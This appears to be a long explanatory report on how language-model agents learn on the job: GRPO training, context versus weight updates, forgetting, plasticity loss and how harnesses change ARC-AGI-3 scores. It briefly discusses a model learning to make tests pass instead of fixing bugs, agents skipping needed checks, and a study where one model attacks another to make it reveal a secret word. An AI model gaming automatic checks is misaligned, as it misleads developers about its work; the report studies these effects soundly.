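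When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one type of network, one kind of task and one training run per agent. They studied sequences because large language models also go through several stages of training, but nobody knows whether such a simple rule would work for them.

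### Training language models to act

Language models learn about goals and plans from human writing, and reinforcement learning can then train them to carry out long tasks with tools. In each attempt to fix a bug, the maintenance agent would run its usual loop on a copy of the project until it finished or ran out of steps. The reward would again be 1 if the project's tests then passed and 0 if they didn't.

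GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the group's average, as in the earlier example with sixteen attempts. Its original form also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and the advantage $A_i$ is how much that attempt counts in the update. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

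| Attempt | First action | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduce the bug | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Reproduce the bug | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Edit the code at once | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Edit the code at once | 0 | −0.58 |

Every choice in an attempt gets the same advantage because the reward arrives only at the end. Reproducing the bug first gets +1.73 from one attempt and −0.58 from another, for a total of +1.15, while editing immediately gets a total of −1.15. If the two actions started out equally likely, one gradient step averaged over the four attempts, with a learning rate of 1, would raise the probability of reproducing the bug first from 50 to about 64 per cent. Real updates are much smaller and apply to every token the model wrote, but usually not to text returned by the tools.

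Four attempts are too few to show that reproducing the bug caused the success. Over thousands of tasks, though, training will strengthen actions that usually help more than it weakens them. It can therefore build habits such as searching the code, checking a result and trying again after a failure into the weights, even if nobody specified them. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that got its reasoning ability mainly from reinforcement learning and learned to correct itself partway through a problem.

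The update strengthens whatever led to the reward, so it has the same weakness as in CoinRun. If the tests pass exactly when the bug is gone, "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" get the same reward on every task, and the model might learn either. Developers could include tasks where a model can do one without the other, much as placing the coin randomly separated it from the end of the level. But a large project has many more possible substitutes for the intended goal than a video game does.

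The CoinRun network had the same goal in every level, so its weights could contain the goal itself. A language model, by contrast, trains on many tasks with different instructions, and no single goal, such as fixing one particular bug, would earn a reward on all of them. The model has to get the goal from its context, so this training favours a general ability to pursue whatever goal is given there. It can also favour anything the tasks have in common, including getting a high score from an automatic check.

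### How fully do models pursue the goals they are given?

Everitt and colleagues tested how fully models use their abilities when pursuing a goal. They measured each skill in a separate subtask and used the results to estimate how well a model would do on the full tasks if it used its abilities fully. The full tasks required the models to gather information, put in mental effort and carry out plans, and most models did worse than estimated.

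A language model may fail at a long job even though it can do each part. A shortfall could come from a weak tendency to pursue the goal or from difficulty combining skills, which the subtasks don't measure. The results also come from early 2025 models, and developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks.

The tests measure how hard a model works toward a goal given in its prompt. A network with a stable goal would have to keep pursuing it when the situation changed, including when its first plan failed. There is some evidence that the Sokoban network does this. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it onto a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. Bush and colleagues also saw it adapt when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. But every level it trained on had the same aim, so these experiments don't show whether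 it would keep a goal when another was available.

The CoinRun network, by contrast, consistently headed for the end of the level, in new levels and across separate training runs, but nobody has shown that it planned. It had no memory from one moment to the next and could have reached the end by reacting to each screen. Planning is therefore not necessary for a steady goal, nor does it show that a network has one.

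With a language model, it is harder to tell whether the weights produce a lasting tendency to pursue a goal, because the scaffolding can put the same goal into the context at every call. A maintenance agent that returns to its task after each interruption may have such a tendency, or it may just be rereading its instructions. One way to find out is to change or remove the instructions partway through and see which behaviour continues. A later section examines further evidence from agents that have run for days or months.

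## Whether experience kept in the context can replace weight updates

A maintenance agent's context can hold records of earlier repairs as well as its instructions. Amodei thinks such records might substitute for learning on the job, but Byrnes doubts it. Most research on learning from context and learning through weight updates has used different tasks and rules for each, so the results are hard to compare. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested both on the same tasks with the same model. Keeping experience in the context helped much more than updating the weights, and doing both worked slightly better than keeping experience in the context alone.

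### One model learning in two ways

The model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model with about nine billion weights. It worked through four streams of related tasks, 109 in all:

- 22 bug reports from xarray, an existing Python project
- 21 file-management tasks that involve writing code to control simulated apps
- 22 experiments in a text-based laboratory, such as measuring a melting point
- 44 faulty queries to repair, all for the same financial database

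The xarray stream is very close to the maintenance agent's job. The tasks in each stream share facts worth learning, such as how the project's code is organised. Each task went as follows:

1. The agent made 16 separate attempts with the same context and weights. The share that succeeded was its score for the task.
2. It then learned from those attempts, by adding one of them to its context, by updating its weights, or both.
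3. It made 16 more attempts, learned from those too, and went on to the next task.

The score for the tenth task therefore depends only on what the agent carried over from the first nine. The researchers ran every stream in five random orders.

The context held up to about 76,000 tokens of transcripts of earlier attempts, including the results. The researchers tried four policies for choosing transcripts. The best one kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding transcripts once the space was full.

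They also tried two kinds of weight update. GRPO makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Self-distillation gives a copy of the model a hint, such as a successful attempt at the same task, and trains the model to choose tokens as the copy does, but without the hint. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| What changed | xarray | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
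| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights (self-distillation) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context (best policy) | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone raised the mean by 20.6 percentage points, and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. The researchers picked the best context policy after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its result, but even the worst of the four policies reached 43.5 per cent.

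Adding GRPO to the best policy gained only another 2.2 points and lowered the score on the file tasks. But GRPO raised the mean under all four policies, by as much as 6.3 points, so the improvement is probably real. Self-distillation helped under two policies and hurt under the other two.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With the transcripts, the agent didn't have to find out the same things again. In the file tasks, it soon rarely looked up how the apps' programming interfaces worked. It also searched the xarray code and looked around the laboratory less often. Its attempts became shorter, and far fewer ran out of time. With GRPO alone, the agent made about as many of these lookups as before, even though it succeeded more often.

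However, the agent also began to skip checks it still needed. A database's layout stays the same from one task to the next, so the agent doesn't need to rediscover it, but it still has to test a newly repaired query. In the last database task of one stream, the original model always ran a query before submitting its answer, but with transcripts in its context, it submitted immediately in all 16 attempts.

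Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agent applies the same shortcut to exploring and checking. A transcript from late in the stream shows an agent that already knew its environment, and a model that imitates it may skip checking as well as exploring.

GRPO can correct this if attempts that skip a check fail more often than others. When the researchers combined GRPO with the context, the agent went back to querying the database before it submitted. It also inspected its work more often in the other streams, but still made few of the lookups that the transcripts had made unnecessary.

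In one file-management task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between its user and three roommates. In one attempt with context alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. In an attempt with both context and GRPO, it divided $119 by four to get $29.75, sent the requests, read them back to check them, and submitted. The agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with both. It checked the final state of the apps in about 6 per cent of attempts with context alone and 44 per cent with both.

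The second agent had also calculated the right amount, so the check may not have made the difference. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their records show which behaviours changed but not which changes caused the extra successes. They suggest testing this by forcing an agent to make such checks or preventing it from doing so.

### Short streams and small updates

The weight updates in this experiment were small. The researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two much thinner tables to an original table of weights $W$:

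$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The adapters had rank 32, so $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows. Together they would contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6 per cent as many as $W$. Training all the weights might have helped more, and so might training for longer, since GRPO took only 352 gradient steps even in the longest stream.

The task streams were also short, which probably favoured keeping experience in the context over updating the weights. When the agent saved its best attempt from every round, its context had room for about three of the 21 earlier xarray tasks under one policy and six under another. Even so few examples raised success from 13 per cent to between 36 and 39 per cent. But a project that runs for years may produce thousands of bug reports, most of which would not fit in the context.

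Weight updates might catch up with context policies on longer streams, but the evidence is slight. On the longest stream, the 44 database tasks, GRPO alone did about as well as the best context policy. Those tasks differ from the others in more than number, so the length of the stream may not be the reason.

The weights retained some of the experience. After one xarray run, the researchers retested the agent on the same tasks, using the policy that saved an attempt from every round. It solved 43.8 per cent of them with its new weights and its context, 32.1 per cent with only the new weights, and 23.6 per cent with only the context. The agent had already seen these tasks, so part of this may be memorisation. After the file tasks, the new weights alone did worse than the original ones.

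GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A maintenance agent can make these attempts on copies of the project, but it can't send 16 versions of an email to the same customer to see which gets the best response.

### Frozen agents that keep records

Other recent studies used larger models but kept their weights frozen. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six areas, including programming, poker and sales forecasting. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with uninformative table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

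A good score could just mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore compared each agent with a copy of itself that started every problem afresh:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{history}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{history}}$ is the agent's average reward when it keeps its history, $r_{\text{fresh}}$ is the average reward of the copy that starts afresh, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. With an average of 0.55 for the agent, 0.4 for the copy and a maximum of 1, the gain is (0.55 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 25 per cent.

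The best result was a gain of 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context. The same model gained 18.2 per cent with a notepad instead. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats systems designed to manage memory. This is a little too strong, because with GPT-5.4 the memory system Mem0 had almost the same gain as plain history, though a lower total reward.

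The agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. They also learned almost nothing from a series of epidemiological studies that experts had judged learnable. But the benchmark didn't test weight updates, so we can't tell whether they would have helped with either problem.

*Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 professional tasks like the chip-maintenance one, each with five levels. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and scaffolding. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback.

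These figures measure how much work an agent completed, not how much it learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would complete $0.75^5$, or 23.7 per cent, of the tasks and pass about 46 per cent of the levels, which is very close to the actual result. The levels get harder, so the real agent may have learned something, but we can't tell from the totals. Feedback and a second submission together raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, and some of that gain comes from having another try.

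In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) studied what a frozen agent can learn from the feedback that ordinary work produces. Their agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, and every agent could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the learning agents wrote a rule for similar situations and saved it in an external memory. The agents went through the whole set of tasks four times.

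| Model | Feedback after each conversation | Success rate over four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | Whether it succeeded | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large | The same, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Whether it succeeded, plus the correct actions after a failure | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, it solved fewer tasks, but it was more likely to repeat a success.

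The agent may have learned only how to do these 97 tasks. By the end of the first round, its memory contained lessons from dozens of other tasks, yet in that round it did about as well as an agent with no memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on a different rule.

They also found that each model improved when it read the rules the other had saved, and they take this as evidence that the memory doesn't merely store answers. But the second model faced the same tasks, so stored answers would have helped it too. The study comes from the company that makes the memory system, and each condition was run only once. It is good evidence that a frozen agent can stop repeating a mistake, which a maintenance agent needs to do, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on a new kind of problem.

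### An experiment that favoured weight updates

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite of what Mirtaheri and colleagues found. Qwen3-8B had to follow several rules at once, such as always using formal English and never revealing a secret word. Another model tried to trick it into breaking a rule, and changed its approach after each failure. The test had 100 scenarios, in five batches of 20.

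The system learned while it worked. It stored each attempt, and a separate process trained a LoRA adapter on the stored attempts. No scenario provided a group of parallel attempts to compare, so the researchers could not use GRPO. They used three other methods instead, including self-distillation.

| Method | Attacks resisted at the end | Loss on earlier batches |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – |
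| Experience in the context | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning methods. The last column compares the model's best score on each earlier batch with its score at the end. The frozen model's scores fell the most. Its weights couldn't change, but new records pushed the oldest ones out of its context.

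The results differed partly because the contexts contained different material. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave their agent complete transcripts, and the best policy used only successful ones. Fallah and colleagues gave theirs the attacks, the verdicts and written feedback, but left out the model's own replies, so it never saw an example of a good defence. They also allowed only 20,000 tokens.

The kind of learning required probably matters more. An agent that reads how an app works can use that fact immediately. The defending model already had its rules in its context but lacked a firm habit of following them under pressure. Each scenario also combined the rules in new ways, so a record of an old attack might not help with a new one. Weight updates can strengthen a habit directly. GRPO's effect on checking in the other experiment fits this explanation, since the agent knew how to run a query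 but had stopped doing so.

Self-distillation came last in one study and first in the other, perhaps partly because the studies used different amounts of training. Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt available for up to 50 updates. When they discarded attempts after one update, self-distillation reached only 45.3 per cent. Mirtaheri and colleagues took three gradient steps per task and didn't reuse old attempts.

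On this evidence, a maintenance agent could learn the layout of its project from its context. If it had a bad habit, such as trusting every bug report, training might correct the habit more reliably than a note in its context would. These experiments don't settle Byrnes's doubt about unfamiliar concepts, because nearly all the tasks used concepts the models had already learned in pretraining.

### Why new training can erase old skills

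The weight updates in these experiments stopped after at most a few hundred scenarios or gradient steps. If the claim is read as being about continual training, the updates never stop, and catastrophic forgetting becomes a serious concern.

Training a network on a new task can change weights that an old task depends on. Suppose a network with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has learned task A, where the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight has no effect on the output for that input, so gradient descent raises only the first weight, to 3. The network now gets task B right, but for task A it outputs 4 instead of 2.

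The network could do both tasks with the weights 3 and −1, because 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 − 0 = 3. Training on task B alone doesn't find these weights because task B doesn't depend on the second weight. If the developers also include examples of task A, a remedy called replay, gradient descent will move toward weights that work for both.

Large networks, too, forget because many skills share the same weights. Besides using replay, developers can reduce forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or by training only a small adapter. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that further training causes more forgetting in larger language models than in smaller ones, and that low-rank updates cause less forgetting than full ones.

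A company can also keep the adapter separate from the original weights and remove it if the agent gets worse. That protects what the model knew before deployment, but not what it has learned since. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how well their agent learned each stream, but not whether it lost general abilities.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning new things, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*.

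In one experiment, a network learned a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in pictures from ImageNet. For each task, it trained on 600 pictures of each kind and was then tested on new ones. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except in the output layer, which was reset. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with only one layer. The tasks were about equally hard on average, and the network didn't have to remember the old ones, so the drop suggests that it had become worse at learning.

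In another experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a network trained from random weights on all 100.

Dead units are part of the explanation. A unit is one of the small calculations in a layer, and a common type outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training changes the weights so that the input is negative for every picture, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights makes no difference to the loss, so the slope is zero and gradient descent can't make the unit active again. The researchers also found that the weights grew large and that the units became more alike. A new network has varied random weights to build on, and long training gradually reduces that variety.

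Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The software keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes:

$$u_{\text{new}} = \beta\,u_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output, the $w_k$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and $\beta$ is a number just below 1 that makes the estimate change slowly. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2 currently contributes 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. A dead unit contributes nothing.

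Occasionally, the software resets a very small share of the units, choosing those with the lowest estimates. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the reset hardly changes the network's output. It then exempts them from resets for a while so they have time to become useful. With this addition, the network kept its ability to learn throughout the series of ImageNet tasks. A simpler method, which shrinks all the weights slightly and adds a little random noise, also helped considerably.

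A reset changes only weights, so the results count against training by gradient descent alone, but not against a fixed architecture. To keep learning indefinitely, a fixed network may need a second kind of weight update, such as resets.

It is unclear whether large language models have the same problem. Dohare and colleagues used much smaller networks, which classified images or controlled a simulated robot. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) list reduced plasticity among the difficulties of frequent weight updates, but the only evidence they cite for it is Dohare and colleagues' study. Language models can still learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining on trillions of words, so pretraining doesn't remove all their plasticity. But they might still lose it over years of updates after deployment, and the 352 gradient steps in Mirtaheri and colleagues' longest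 stream are far too few to tell.

### Moving experience from the context into the weights

If frequent weight updates are risky and the context is limited, an agent could use both, updating its weights less often than its context. Dorovatas and colleagues propose a system that saves new experience in an external memory and uses it immediately through the context. Occasionally, when it has gathered enough, the system replays those memories and trains the main model on what they have in common. They compare this to a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex learns from them slowly, partly during sleep.

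They argue that an agent with permanently frozen weights must either let its memory grow without limit or compress it and risk losing something important. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test the complete system. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context and GRPO together did best, which gives the proposal some support, although the agent in that study updated its weights after every round.

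Under this plan, the maintenance agent would rely on its notes all week to recall what it discovered about Windows on Monday. After some months, training might teach it the more general habit of checking how a repair works on each operating system.

Training on a document normally takes many gradient steps. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from Sakana AI, describes a faster method. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads the document once and outputs the weights of a LoRA adapter. With this adapter, the language model can answer questions about the document without the text in its context.

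The developers train the hypernetwork in advance on many documents. For each document, they compare the answers of a model that can read it with those of a model that has only the adapter, then adjust the hypernetwork to make the answers more similar. In a test that hid one fact in a long text, the model with the adapter almost always answered correctly, even when the text was more than four times as long as its context window.

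Methods like this blur the distinction between context and weights. The adapter changes the language model's weights, but no gradient descent runs when the document arrives, and the hypernetwork stays frozen. These methods save space in the context and the computation needed to reread the document. But finding a fact in a long text is much easier than combining thousands of experiences, some of which contradict each other.

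They also don't resolve Byrnes's doubt about the textbook on an unfamiliar science, because the frozen hypernetwork would have to make sense of the book in one reading.

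## How much of an agent's performance comes from scaffolding

A frozen network can benefit from new experience only if the software around it, called a harness, keeps that experience in the context. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems learn, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the same puzzle games through two different harnesses, without changing its weights. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

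### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, so it must infer the goal as well as pursue it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring worked when the benchmark came out. For each level, the software compared the agent's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

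$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If the person needed 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 12 scores 69 per cent. An agent that forgets what it found out and repeats a few experiments can therefore lose many points, even if it finishes the level.

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier in the game. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness as the company found it in July. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness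 preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets too long.

Suppose Astra works out over several moves that a door opens only when two switches are on. With the Standard harness, it must write this in its notes or work it out again later. With the Provider Adapter, its earlier reasoning is still available at the next move.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before it acts.

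| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Chance may be part of the reason, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

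ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same interface and has to decide what to write down. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

The Provider Adapter gives the model no outside information about the games. Everything it preserves came from the games or from Astra's own work on them, so the extra points measure how much the model's score drops when software discards its reasoning. ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning, so it can't tell which parts were useful.

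### New models on the same harness

The best score on the official harness rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months, mostly because of new models.

| Model | Score on the official harness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best in March 2026) | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

The harness did change slightly during this time. ARC Prize announced in a series of posts, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, that it had reworded the instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. The new wording may have helped later models a little, but it can't explain much of the rise, since most of the rise came after the change.

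A shared harness may also suit some companies' models better than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came from the interface. This objection applies less to the rise from Sol to Astra, because both are OpenAI models.

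On the Standard harness, Astra's and Sol's scores differ by 54.9 points. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, a comparison that changes both the model and the harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did the same.

### Testing two models on two harnesses

To separate the two influences, researchers can test two models on two harnesses. Let $S(m,h)$ be the score of model $m$ on harness $h$. The harness effect is the change in one model's score when the harness changes. The model effect is the change in the score on one harness when the model changes. The interaction is the difference between the two harness effects:

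$$I = \big[S(m_2,h_2) - S(m_2,h_1)\big] - \big[S(m_1,h_2) - S(m_1,h_1)\big]$$

If $I$ is zero, the new harness adds the same number of points to both models.

We can compare Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench scores for two harnesses of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that rewrites its own scaffolding. The minimal harness is the one the system started with, and the evolved harness is the best one it produced. Each score is the percentage of tasks solved.

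| Model | Minimal harness | Evolved harness | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23 | 33 | +10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 59.5 | +40.5 |
| **Model effect** | −4 | +26.5 | **Interaction: 30.5** |

Claude looks slightly worse than o3-mini with the minimal harness but far better with the evolved one. A company that compared them only with the minimal harness would probably buy the wrong model.

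These figures also show that the share of an agent's performance that comes from its scaffolding depends on whether we change the harness or the model first. Going from o3-mini on the minimal harness to Claude on the evolved one adds 36.5 points. If we change the harness first, it adds 10 points, or 27 per cent of the total gain, and the model adds the rest. If we change the model first, the score falls by 4 points, and the harness then adds 40.5, or 111 per cent of the total gain.

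The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages the gain from each change over both orders of making the changes. It gives the harness 25.25 points, or 69 per cent. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it doesn't predict what either change would do. Switching to the evolved harness would add 10 points with o3-mini and 40.5 with Claude.

Claude may have gained more because it was better at using the new tools. The harness had evolved with an earlier Claude model, so it may also have suited Claude better. A comparison of only two models can't separate these explanations.

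Astra's scores show the opposite pattern if we treat low and maximum effort as two models. Extra reasoning adds 45.2 points on the Standard harness but only 0.6 on the Provider Adapter, an interaction of −44.6. Most of this interaction comes from the upper limit on the score, because the low-effort run had already reached 98 per cent on the Provider Adapter and more reasoning could add very little. The share of missing points that the harness recovers is a fairer measure here, and it is about the same at both settings (98 per cent at low effort and 96 per cent at maximum). These scores therefore don't establish that good memory makes reasoning almost unnecessary, and harder games might show that reasoning still matters a great deal.

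The company with the maintenance agent could run the same kind of test on 100 old bugs, trying both its old and new models on both its old and new harnesses. If each combination fixes about half the bugs, each of the four success rates has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The interaction is calculated from all four rates, so its standard error is 10 points if the errors are independent. Using the same bugs for every combination should reduce this, but the company would still need many more than 100 bugs to detect a modest interaction reliably.

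### Harnesses that contain part of the solution

A harness can also raise a score because it contains its designers' knowledge of the task. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was made for and 0 on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly measures what the designers knew about the game.

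ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows how much scaffolding can raise scores. In April 2026, when the best models still scored around 1 per cent or less on the official test, ARC Prize got 95.3 per cent on the public games with a harness into which it had built as much human intelligence as possible. In May, a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw got 5.2 per cent with memory and the ability to run code. DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share files and build a working model of each game, got 38.1 per cent. These scores don't isolate the effect of the harness, because entries can use different models.

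Companies that make agent software have since reported much higher scores. Agno reports 96.15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games in an elaborate harness, while OpenAI reports 13.3 per cent in the official harness. Agno also ran other models with what its table labels a GPT-5.6 seed. If the seed contained what GPT-5.6 had already learned about these games, the results show that one model can use another's notes, but they are weak evidence of how well the second model learns. Two such runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 and 88.78 per cent, so differences of several points between single runs may mean very little.

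Strands Agents reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its open-source agent toolkit, and compares this with the model's official score of 30.16 per cent. The result is more interesting than one from a purpose-built harness because the toolkit wasn't made for these games. But the official score comes from unpublished games that outsiders can't run, so the two figures presumably come from different games. The company also has an interest in a high score.

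Moving a harness to new tasks is a good way to find out whether it contains general methods or answers to particular tasks. The Duke harness failed this test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's harness did much better than the Duke harness when it moved from SWE-bench to Polyglot, probably because its editing tools are useful in almost any project. The maintenance agent's harness will contain a lot of knowledge about one project, which is fine for the company that owns the project. It is a problem only if someone takes the agent's success there as evidence of what the model could do elsewhere.

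### A harness the model has trained with

OpenAI's July experiment tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the 25 public games. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

OpenAI's explanation is that it trains its models with both features. Training this way does little to teach a model to copy its conclusions into visible notes, so the official harness puts the model in a situation that was rare or absent in training.

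This is plausible, and it means we can't treat the Provider Adapter as an extra part added to a finished model, because the weights already suit it. The same is true of any harness that developers use in reinforcement learning. *WHALE* (2026) explains that training adapts a model to the current harness's prompts, tools, observations and stopping rules, and changes the length of its answers and how it reasons.

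The Standard harness gives all companies the same interface, but it favours training that teaches models to keep good notes. ARC Prize can reasonably reply that keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure, while OpenAI can reply that its customers don't use the models this way. Both scores are useful, but a company choosing a model for its own product should care more about the score with the harness it will use.

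OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the improvement comes from this familiarity. Retained reasoning would probably help any model that could read it, even one that hadn't trained with it. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with retained reasoning and one with only its own notes, and running each on both harnesses. If each copy did best on the harness it had trained with, familiarity would explain much of the improvement.

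### Changing the harness and the weights together

If harness and weights have to suit each other, it makes sense to improve both. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a task that is scored automatically. The agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the complete record of each run and chooses whether to rewrite the agent's harness or train a LoRA adapter on its weights.

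One task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges. With the first harness, which a model wrote from the task description, accuracy was 13.5 per cent. Rewriting the harness raised accuracy to 50.0 per cent, where progress stopped. The system then switched to training the weights, and accuracy reached 70.1 per cent. Combining harness changes with weight training also beat harness changes alone on the other two tasks, which were to write fast code for a graphics processor and to remove noise from measurements of gene activity.

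Hebbar and colleagues conclude that harness changes improve how the agent searches and acts, while weight updates give the model an intuition for the subject that no prompt or harness could. The legal task gives only weak support for this. By the time progress stopped, the harness itself included a conventional text classifier that had learned from labelled examples which sequences of characters go with which charge. The weight updates rewarded the language model for writing better classification scripts, so it may have become better at programming without learning any more law.

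The final score of 70.1 per cent is probably too high. During training, the system calculated rewards by running the scripts on the same test cases it used to report accuracy, so the model could have learned to write scripts that happened to suit those cases.

The experiment also did not test the original harness with trained weights, one of the four possible combinations. Harness changes came first on every task and produced 36.5 of the 56.6 points gained on the legal task, or about 64 per cent. Training the weights first might have given a very different split, as it did with the programming agents. The results do suggest that the weights were limiting the agent once the harness stopped improving.

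*WHALE* takes a more regular approach. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights and $h_k$ the harness after $k$ cycles. Each cycle trains the model with the current harness, and then looks for a harness that suits the newly trained model:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \text{Train}(\theta_k;\, h_k), \qquad h_{k+1} = \text{Search}(h_k;\, \theta_{k+1})$$

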